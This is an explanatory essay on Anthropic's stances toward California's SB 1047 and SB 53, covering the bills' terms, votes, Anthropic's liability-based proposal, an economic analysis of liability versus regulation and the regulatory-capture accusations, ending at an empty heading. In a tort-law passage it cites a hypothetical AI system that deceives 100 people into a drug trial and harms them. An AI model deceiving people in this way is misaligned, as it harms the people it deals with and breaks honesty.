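# Anthropic's positions on California's SB 1047 and SB 53

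## The two California bills and what Anthropic said about them

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills about catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 53, a narrower bill, became law in September 2025 and has been in force since 1 January 2026.

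Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, told lawmakers in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 if they amended it. Lawmakers made some of the changes Anthropic requested, and in August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that the company was not certain of this. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

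"Support if amended" is a formal position in the California legislature. An organisation that takes it lists the changes that would win its support, and does not support the bill as it stands. Anthropic did not take the harsher position, "oppose unless amended".

### What SB 1047 required in July 2024

Anthropic's July letter concerned the 3 July 2024 text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). That text applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training both used more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) and required computing power costing more than $100 million at market prices. Probably no model of the time met the first condition. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, put the threshold at roughly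 ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model and took over the duties. Below that threshold, the original developer stayed responsible for the modified copy, even if a stranger had modified it. The committee doubted that any developer could meet this responsibility. It cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was originally trained on about 13 trillion tokens (small chunks of text), and OpenAI guidance implying that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. A developer would have been vouching for a very wide range of changes that other people might make.

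The harms at issue were very large. "Critical harm" covered these cases:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model gave precise instructions for the attack
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it
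- other grave harms of comparable severity

The definitions put no number on "mass casualties". They excluded harm from information that people could get without a covered model.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety plan (a "safety and security protocol"). The plan had to name specific tests and the results that would count as good enough. It had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests and check whether the developer had followed the plan. It also had to describe when the developer would shut a model down. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so open models that other people had downloaded did not need a kill switch.

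The plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a developer who followed it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The bill defined the phrase only as not meaning full or practical certainty. Developers needed some degree of confidence about a model that did not exist yet, but the bill did not specify how much.

Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place, and make the model's actions as traceable as it reasonably could. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited release. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. From 2028, the developer also had to hire an outside auditor each year. It had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights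 (the numbers that make up a trained model), within 72 hours, according to the June analysis.

The reports and certificates would have gone to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. According to the June analysis, the Division would also have issued guidance and standards, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and charged developers fees to cover its costs. From 2027 it could have changed the computing threshold by regulation, though only the legislature could change the $100 million floor. Developers would not have needed a state license to train or release a model.

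The bill also protected employees who reported safety concerns, required operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers were training covered models, and proposed a public computing cluster called CalCompute for researchers and startups.

### What the state could do, and when

Much of the later argument is about enforcement, and it needs a little law.

A civil penalty is money that a court orders a rule-breaker to pay to the state. It is not a criminal fine and does not require a victim to come forward. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as an order to take a model offline. Tort liability is the general duty to compensate people for injuries one wrongfully causes. California had such a rule long before any AI bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) restates the rule that people are responsible for injuries they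 cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill.

An ordinary negligence suit begins after an injury, and the injured person has to show that the defendant's carelessness caused it. A penalty or an injunction can come earlier, after a company breaks a rule but before any harm occurs. State action at that stage is called pre-harm enforcement.

SB 1047 allowed some enforcement before harm occurred. Under the bill's June terms, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, damages for people harmed, and the shutdown or deletion of a model, but only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The committee described the civil penalty separately and attached no such condition to it, so a developer with an inadequate safety plan risked a penalty even if its model had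 hurt nobody. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model at the $100 million floor, those maximums would be at least $10 million and $30 million.

Lawmakers revised the enforcement clause on 3 July. According to the official digest, the new version lists unlawful acts for which the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner could bring a civil action.

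### From committee to veto, and then to SB 53

A California bill starts in one house, in this case the Senate. Policy committees hold hearings on it and can amend it, and a bill that would cost the state money also goes through the Appropriations Committee. The full house then votes, and the other house repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first house must approve the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it almost never does.

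According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024 and the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it on 2 July. The bill still had to clear the Assembly Appropriations Committee and the two floor votes, so Anthropic's first letter came late in the process, but Wiener could still change the text.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
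| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 23 July 2024 | Anthropic writes to lawmakers: support if amended |
| 15 August 2024 | The Assembly Appropriations Committee passes the bill with amendments that meet part of Anthropic's requests |
| 21 August 2024 | Amodei writes to Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs |
| 28 August 2024 | The Assembly passes the amended bill, 49–15 |
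| Late August 2024 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 29–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 8 September 2025 | Anthropic endorses SB 53 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

The two August vote counts come from press releases by Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The legislative tracker in Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the votes as 48–16 and 30–9, but the margins were wide according to both sources.

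According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), the August amendments aimed to make the bill more palatable to the technology industry. Reuters reporter Jahnavi Nidumolu wrote in *Anthropic says California AI bill’s benefits likely outweigh costs* that Wiener relied in part on Anthropic's input for the amendments.

Newsom attributed his veto partly to concerns about which models the bill covered, and he then convened a working group to draft a policy framework for frontier models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes SB 53 as part of this sequence of events. According to the analysis, Wiener last amended the bill on 5 September 2025, and the committee heard it on 11 September. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, when the text was nearly finished, whereas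 in 2024 the company had negotiated over SB 1047 while that bill was still changing.

### Who else took sides on SB 1047

Most of the large AI companies that commented on the bill opposed it or had concerns. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle AI regulation and that the bill created an uncertain legal environment, Nidumolu reported. Google and Meta each sent Wiener a letter of concern, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a bad place to develop and deploy AI. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta vice president Rob Sherman wrote that the bill would also endanger the open-source models that startups rely on and would depend on standards that did not exist. By late August, Anthropic was publicly more favorable towards the bill than Google had been, although Google's parent company, Alphabet, is one of Anthropic's investors.

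The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). It called the requirements premature, said they duplicated federal work, and feared they would deter small firms from building on open-source models. It also cited Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, California Democrats in Congress who had raised concerns about the bill's scope.

Some of the best-known researchers in the field supported the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They argued that some catastrophic risks could emerge within years and that the largest developers had already voluntarily promised many of the bill's measures.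 They also stressed that the bill let companies assess their own risks and did not impose strict liability, which would have made them liable for a catastrophe regardless of fault. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

The two camps were partly addressing different concerns about small business. Bengio and colleagues answered the worry about startups by pointing to the $100 million floor, which comes close to settling who had legal duties under the bill. But it doesn't resolve the open-source worry. Small firms build on models that large companies give away, and a large company that had to answer for what strangers did to its model might stop giving it away. Nobody could show in 2024 how likely that was, since the bill had never been in force. Still, the Assembly committee's doubts about fine-tuning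 suggest that lobbyists had not simply invented the worry.

### The dispute over Anthropic's motives

In the fourteen months from July 2024, Anthropic first withheld its support from SB 1047, then gave it lukewarm approval after lawmakers amended it, and finally endorsed SB 53, a narrower bill. The dispute is over why a company that calls for AI regulation took these positions.

The capture reading is that Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt its rivals. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation to benefit itself at the public's expense. The self-protection reading is that Anthropic wanted weak rules for itself and used its influence over SB 1047 to get them. The consistent-stance reading is that Anthropic asked for the same safety rules throughout, and its support rose as the bills came closer to them.

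## Anthropic's argument for changing SB 1047

Anthropic made its case in two letters. Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, signed the first on 23 July 2024 and sent it to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Amodei signed the second, to Governor Newsom, on 21 August. The July letter is a negotiating document with a long list of requested changes. By August the bill's text was nearly final, and Amodei assessed it more openly in his letter, where he also admitted a weakness in relying on transparency alone.

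### The safety core and the three objections

In the July letter, Anthropic (2024) accepted the bill's premise. It thought AI systems would probably soon be able to help people carry out large cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and to act destructively on their own. It also wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks, so the law should provide them.

Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that frontier companies should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about how it works, and have an incentive to make it effective. Anthropic already had such a plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tests each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities and tightens its safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the startup Magic had similar policies, and 16 companies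 had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish theirs. Anthropic had applied its policy to two product launches. It called the burden reasonable for any company that could afford to spend $100 million training a model.

Anthropic objected mainly to broad enforcement of the "reasonable assurance" standard before any harm had occurred. It thought this might suit a mature industry, but argued that AI safety researchers were still working out what good practice was, and that the state could easily require the wrong things. As evidence, it said that senior staff, including Amodei, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. This account comes from one company with an interest in lighter enforcement, but it is believable, and the policy was less than a year old at the time.

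Anthropic also objected to the new state bodies and powers that such enforcement would need. The Frontier Model Division would have had a vague mandate and no first-hand experience of building frontier models, and Anthropic thought it might harm startups and independent developers as well as the large companies it was meant to oversee.

Finally, Anthropic wanted to drop several provisions that it thought did little to prevent catastrophes. These included rules on uniform pricing for computing power and models, some labour provisions, and a duty for cloud providers to collect customer data, which Anthropic said duplicated federal requirements.

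### The deterrence model

In place of pre-harm enforcement, Anthropic proposed what it called a deterrence model:

1. A company that spends more than $100 million training a model must write and publish a safety plan. The state does not decide or enforce what the plan contains.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state acts only to make sure that companies publish their plans and tell the truth about following them.
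3. If a catastrophe occurs, and a company's plan fell short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to it, the company shares liability, even if someone else helped to cause the catastrophe.

Anthropic called the liability rule the core of the proposal. It argued that courts do not hold a laptop's manufacturer responsible when a terrorist plans an attack on the laptop, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent the attack, but that an AI developer can train its model to avoid helping. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate how people might use their models to cause a catastrophe, and to take reasonable measures against it.

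If a developer were sued over a terrorist attack, it would probably argue that the terrorist was to blame. Anthropic's rule would have made that defence harder, and Anthropic described the whole bill as mostly a way to strengthen and clarify existing tort law for this situation. The published plans would serve as evidence, because a court could compare a developer's conduct with what the developer and its competitors had said was reasonable. That standard could rise as companies learned more.

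The laptop comparison is less helpful for open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot stop a stranger from retraining it to help with an attack. After release, the developer's position is closer to the laptop maker's, although it chose to publish the weights.

Anthropic's detailed requests would have left the state slightly more power than the three-part summary suggests. The state could also have acted against imminent catastrophic risks and against companies that failed to implement their plans. But it could not have objected to a plan that promised very little, and specific commitments would have exposed a company to more legal risk than vague ones. Only the liability rule would have given companies a legal reason to write a demanding plan.

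Anthropic asked for many smaller changes too. These were the main ones:

| Subject | SB 1047 in July 2024 | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division; the Government Operations Agency could raise the threshold for covered models |
| Safety plans | Developers file them with the Division | Developers publish a redacted version and keep a copy for five years |
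| Tests in the plan | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat | Less precision |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Fine-tuned models | A new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations | A new covered model from $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater |
| Whistleblowers | Protection extends to contractors and subcontractors | Direct employees only, for reports of false statements or breaches of the plan |
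| Certificates | Under penalty of perjury | No mention of perjury or criminal penalties |
| Court-ordered remedies | Deletion of a model's weights | "Full securing": deletion of all but a few highly secure copies |
| Critical harm | Includes other grave harms of comparable severity | No such catch-all; an exclusion for US military and intelligence operations |

Nearly all of these changes would have reduced developers' duties. The liability rule is the main exception, so Anthropic's claim that its version would still make AI safer depends heavily on that rule.

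Anthropic said it was "committed to supporting the bill if all of our proposed amendments are made", but that it "may or may not support the bill" if lawmakers accepted only some of them.

### What Amodei told the governor

Lawmakers accepted some but not all of Anthropic's requests. In an August letter, Amodei described the result as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic (2024) saw three benefits in the amended text.

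The bill would make every covered developer adopt a safety plan and be honest about it. Some companies still had no plan, others had been vague about theirs, and no rule stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. The bill would also tie a developer's liability to the quality of its plan, which Anthropic expected to encourage effective plans. It would give companies a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in more powerful models.

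Amodei's first worry was about auditors. Lawmakers had abolished the Frontier Model Division but moved some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency, which could set binding requirements for private auditors. Developers would have to undergo audits but not adopt the auditors' recommendations. The auditors would check compliance with the entire bill, including its "reasonable care" language. Anthropic feared that the state could bring back prescriptive standards through its requirements for auditors, although it thought on balance that this would not happen. Anthropic had not mentioned the audit requirement in July.

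Anthropic was also concerned that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred. It still considered the deadlines for reporting incidents too short, and it repeated its complaints about the provisions on cloud customers and whistleblowers. It expected the burdens to be manageable if state officials used their powers with restraint.

Amodei wrote that some AI regulation was urgent because serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, but that methods for reducing the risk were changing too quickly for fixed rules. He thought the federal government might be the best regulator in theory, but he doubted that Congress would act in time.

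He called three elements essential to any law on frontier models:

- transparent safety and security practices, so that the public can check whether companies follow their plans
- incentives to make those plans effective at preventing catastrophes
- as little collateral damage as possible, with no burdens beyond those needed to reduce the risk

He blamed some of the opposition to SB 1047 on its supporters, who in his view had neglected collateral damage until very late.

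Amodei also argued that transparency alone was not enough, because companies could announce very weak practices and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". He suggested adding harder incentives, such as stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators who are rewarded for preventing them, and regulation of insurance. The letter links to a 2023 paper on private regulators by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

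This warning applies to Anthropic's July proposal and to SB 53, which has no liability clause. If the threat of liability turned out to be weak, little except public disapproval would stop companies from publishing weak plans under the deterrence model.

### Why liability may be too weak

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether the responsible company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

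One reason to favour Anthropic's approach is that developers know more about their models than a state agency does. Another is that liability costs less to enforce than regulation. Shavell (2012) found this in a simple model, because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm has occurred, while regulators check compliance whether or not anyone is hurt.

The chance of a lawsuit is harder to judge. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Weil (2024) expects harm from AI to be easier to trace to a particular company than climate damage is. Under Anthropic's proposed rule, though, victims would also have to show that a defect in the company's plan contributed to the catastrophe.

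The most serious problem is that a company may be "judgment proof", meaning it cannot pay in full what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Other people bear the losses beyond $30,000, so those losses do not affect how careful that person decides to be.

As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe would do $50 billion of harm and an AI developer could pay at most $5 billion. A $20 million precaution would reduce the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

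| | Society as a whole | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected saving from the precaution (0.1 percent of that loss) | $50 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $20 million | $20 million |
| Net result | $30 million gain | $15 million loss |

The precaution is well worth taking, but liability alone will not lead a developer that considers only its own finances to take it.

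*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) expresses the problem in general terms. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. A company with assets y, which victims will sue with probability q, instead minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The table assumes that a lawsuit is certain. If the probability were 50%, the precaution would save the developer $2.5 million in expected damages, and the developer would break even only if it could pay $20 billion.

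Anthropic's approach therefore gets weaker as the harm grows. SB 1047 covered damage from $500 million upwards. A developer with $5 billion could pay for a $500 million disaster in full, so the approach works reasonably well at that size. But the largest catastrophes are the main reason to have a law like SB 1047.

This also undermines an advantage that Anthropic claimed for its proposal. The company wrote in July that honest sceptics of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it, "though they do so at their own peril". In the example, the sceptical company would bear $5 billion of the loss and other people would bear the remaining $45 billion. Shavell's 1983 model also implies that a company with limited assets will take even less care if it underestimates the risk.

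Penalties and injunctions imposed before harm occurs do not have this weakness, because they do not require a company to pay for a catastrophe. Under SB 1047's June terms, a first violation involving a $200 million model could have cost the developer $20 million. The developer in the example would take the precaution if it were sure to pay that much for skipping it. So the pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic wanted to narrow was the part of the bill best suited to companies that could not pay for the damage they caused, provided the state knew which precautions to demand.

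### The difference that negligence makes

The example is too hard on Anthropic in assuming strict liability, because Anthropic's "reasonable care" standard is a negligence rule. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) explains that under such a rule, a company would pay damages only if it took less care than the courts require.

Suppose courts would treat the $20 million precaution as part of reasonable care, so that a developer that takes it escapes liability. If the total risk without the precaution is 1 percent, skipping it means an expected loss of $50 million (1 percent of $5 billion), so the developer will spend the $20 million. It will do so whenever the total risk is above 0.4 percent. Shavell made the general point in 1986 that limited assets are less of a problem under negligence, though a company with few enough assets will still be careless.

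Anthropic's proposed wording would have reduced this advantage by making a developer liable only if the defect in its plan "materially contributed" to the catastrophe. If courts took that to mean catastrophes that the precaution would have prevented, skipping the precaution would again cost the developer only $5 million in expectation. Under a looser reading, the expected cost would be between $5 million and $50 million.

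Weil, who wants liability at the centre of AI policy, prefers strict liability to negligence because negligence only pushes companies to adopt well-established safety practices and gives them little reason to invent better ones. Anthropic expected best practices to emerge from the companies' own plans. If most of those plans were weak, a company with a weak plan could argue that it had taken reasonable care because it had met the industry's standard.

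### Insurance and reputation

Insurance could let developers compensate more victims than they could afford to on their own. Insurers that charge careless companies more also give them a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong.

But companies that cannot pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy full insurance. In the invented example, nine-tenths of the premium for $50 billion of cover would go towards losses that the developer would never have paid. The state could make insurance compulsory, but in Shavell's 1986 model that works only if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they cannot, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care.

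The insurance market is also too small to cover the largest disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and therefore much of what SB 1047 meant by critical harm. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. He is optimistic about regulation through insurance, but thinks the government would have to require catastrophe cover, ideally from a specialised insurer owned by the developers it covers.

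Reports about AI companies' actual insurance support this. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), a summary of the same story, adds that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. S&P Global, also citing the Financial Times, reported that AIG and other large insurers had asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI claims. The lawsuits in these reports are mostly about copyright, and insurers would presumably be even more cautious about covering a biological attack.

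Trout considers it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. He was much less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might not have been able to raise the money from investors. His figures are from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion, and the company has grown many times over since. In 2024, though, Google would have had a stronger financial reason than Anthropic to be careful under Anthropic's proposed liability rule.

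Weil also suggests dealing with harms too large to pay for by making companies pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would then receive an extra $20 million in punitive damages, and the developer would pay for the larger risk while it was still solvent. This would need a change in the law, because courts usually require malice or recklessness to award punitive damages. It would also work only if a near miss came before the catastrophe. Anthropic proposed nothing similar, and its liability rule applied only after a catastrophe had occurred.

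Reputation is a better reply than it may first appear, because a catastrophe could destroy a developer's future business and its owners could lose far more than victims would ever collect. If the developer in the example expected to lose another $15 billion from lost future business, the precaution would pay for itself. A loss of that size is plausible for a company whose value comes mostly from expected growth.

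But a serious accident at one AI company could also hurt the reputation of the others. Trout compares such an accident to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and expects it to damage the whole industry. A careless company would bear only part of that damage, and its careful competitors would bear the rest. Companies also already feared losing business in 2024, without any new law, and Anthropic still told lawmakers that companies' incentives were inadequate.

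### What regulators did not know

Anthropic's strongest argument is that nobody knew enough in 2024 to write good rules. A mandatory precaution that costs $20 million and does not reduce the risk wastes money and may take staff away from something useful. Weil expects even capable regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax. He adds that rules are good at spreading established practices but poor at getting companies to look for new ones.

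Shavell's work gives this argument some support, but it does not favour liability alone. In Shavell's 1983 model, the regulator does not know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability alone is best if companies can always pay and victims always sue, while regulation alone is best if companies have very few assets or victims rarely sue. Between those extremes, the best policy combines the two. The standard is then usually lower than under regulation alone, because liability leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

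On this view, the state should have set a modest minimum for the content of safety plans and added liability on top. Anthropic wanted the liability without the minimum. Anthropic has a fair answer, because Shavell assumes a regulator who knows how well precautions work and lacks information only about individual companies. Anthropic was describing a situation in which even the developers did not know which precautions worked.

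That answer creates a problem for Anthropic's own proposal. To decide whether a company took reasonable care, a judge or jury has to know what reasonable care would have been, which would require much of the knowledge that Anthropic said a state agency lacked. Strict liability would avoid this problem, because the court would only have to establish the harm and who caused it. Under Anthropic's rule, the court would have more evidence than a regulator writing rules in advance, because it would know how a particular system had failed, but it would have that evidence only after the catastrophe.

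Ignorance was probably deeper in some areas than in others. Weil accepts that some prescriptive security rules for frontier models may be justified, along with government help, because companies may be unable to keep out hackers working for foreign states. Anthropic's July proposal let each company decide the content of its whole plan, including security.

In his August 2024 letter, Amodei wrote that prescriptive rules could make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years.

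## The charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic told lawmakers that its proposed changes would make SB 1047 less wasteful and better at preventing catastrophes. Some of its critics, mostly in venture capital and on the political right, say Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI so that governments will write rules that it can afford and its competitors cannot. The charge draws on a respected branch of economics, which gives a fairly clear idea of what a company seeking regulatory capture would ask for.

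### How a company can profit from regulation

The classic text on regulatory capture is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that applies to them and that it mainly serves their interests. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but economists now associate the idea with him.

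Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new firms, help against substitutes for its product, and fixed prices. He thought control over entry was usually worth more to an industry than a subsidy, because subsidies attract new firms that want a share. He gave the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938.

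Government help against substitute products matters just as much in the dispute over AI. In Stigler's example, butter producers want the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. He also described how railways fought the first long-distance trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

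Companies rarely ask for such rules in their own name. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained in 1983 how private interests and moral causes can end up supporting the same regulation. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had earlier reviewed costly regulations for the government and was surprised to find that some companies feared he would remove the rules. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal alcohol when the bars are shut.

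In the capture argument, safety researchers are the Baptists, who support regulation on principle, and Anthropic is the bootlegger, which profits from it. This could be true even if Anthropic is honest about the risks, since a company can sincerely fear a technology and also profit from rules about it. The researchers could also be right about the risks.

For any of this to work, a rule has to hurt some companies more than others. Fixed compliance costs are the usual way. Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year, whatever its size. A company with revenue of $5 billion loses 0.1 percent of it, while one with revenue of $50 million loses 10 percent and may have to close. If the large company then gains more than $5 million in profit from the small one's former customers, the rule has made it richer. This requires three things:

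- the rule applies to the small company
- the cost does not shrink with the company's size
- the small company was taking business that the large one could win

Economists have described effects of this kind in several industries. Sam Peltzman says that large firms can bear the costs of drug approval far better than small innovators can, and that many smaller banks left the market after the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 (summarised in Conversable Economist, 2022). He accepts that such rules may still be good for health or safety overall.

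A third example is closer to Anthropic's situation. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to federal limits on cotton dust once they had complied with them, and he presumed that the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Similarly, Anthropic had already written a safety plan and applied it to its products before SB 1047 came to a vote, so a law requiring such plans would have cost it less than it would have cost a developer starting from nothing. Carpenter and Moss, who quote Viscusi in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think he drew his conclusion too quickly, because the rules might also have lasted through inertia or public support.

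### What the accusers say

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known accusation on 14 October 2025, when he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

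Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. According to 404 Media, Clark compared AI systems to a mysterious creature and argued that companies should be open about what they are building and listen to people's concerns.

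The post did not mention a bill, but it came two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, and The Decoder reported that the criticism centred on Anthropic's support for that law. Sacks's claim about the "frenzy" is therefore partly about California, and it fits SB 1047 badly because Wiener introduced that bill with three advocacy groups as sponsors and Anthropic declined to support it as written. Other states were also acting by mid-2025. New York's legislature had passed a bill in June, and Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative, had introduced another in Michigan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Anthropic may have encouraged this activity by endorsing SB 53 and opposing a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, but that is much less than being principally responsible for it.

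The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes a broader complaint on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech", which includes startups and open-source developers. It argues that many state AI bills, such as proposals in California and New York, burden even small developers with no ties to those states, and that the costs far outweigh the local benefits. This argument is about state legislation, and its strength does not depend on Anthropic.

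A January 2026 commentary in Fortune also made the fixed-cost argument, saying that in many places a three-person team building a tool to screen job applicants has the same basic obligations as a company with a thousand employees. That may be a fair criticism of laws about AI in hiring, but it doesn't apply to SB 1047 or SB 53, which concern companies that train the most powerful general models.

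Sacks repeated his accusation in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the theory behind it is that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from other AI startups and open-source models.

The conservative columnist Erick Erickson made the most detailed version of the case a month later in Townhall. Amodei had just published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. Erickson's main arguments were these:

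- Audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb and a startup cannot.
- Amodei's essay did not mention product liability, which grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic money.
- Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, also fund groups that campaign for AI regulation.
- If Congress created an approval process based on model size, Anthropic would get through it and startups would not.
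- Meta would have the most to lose, because its open models compete with Anthropic's and Anthropic can neither buy nor outspend them.

Erickson disclosed that Claude wrote the column and that he made only a few edits. He had asked it to connect the various points, and he reported its conclusion that together they looked like a campaign for regulatory capture. A language model can write a persuasive case for many positions, so Claude's agreement is not independent evidence, and the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

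Erickson's arguments are about federal policy in 2026, and the column does not mention either California bill. On liability, the evidence from 2024 points against him, because Anthropic called its liability rule the core of its proposal for SB 1047, and by Erickson's own test that rule would have cost it money. The evidence from 2024 does not support his point about audits either, because Amodei complained to Newsom about the powers SB 1047 gave auditors. SB 53 has no audit requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates sought one unsuccessfully in the California and New York laws, and that Illinois later included one. Even under the federal FRONTIER Act, audits would depend on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).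 That bill had still not passed in November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Anthropic's accusers also have financial interests. Andreessen Horowitz makes money when startups do well, and Sacks is an investor too. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, just as Anthropic's commercial interests don't make its letters wrong.

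### Anthropic's replies

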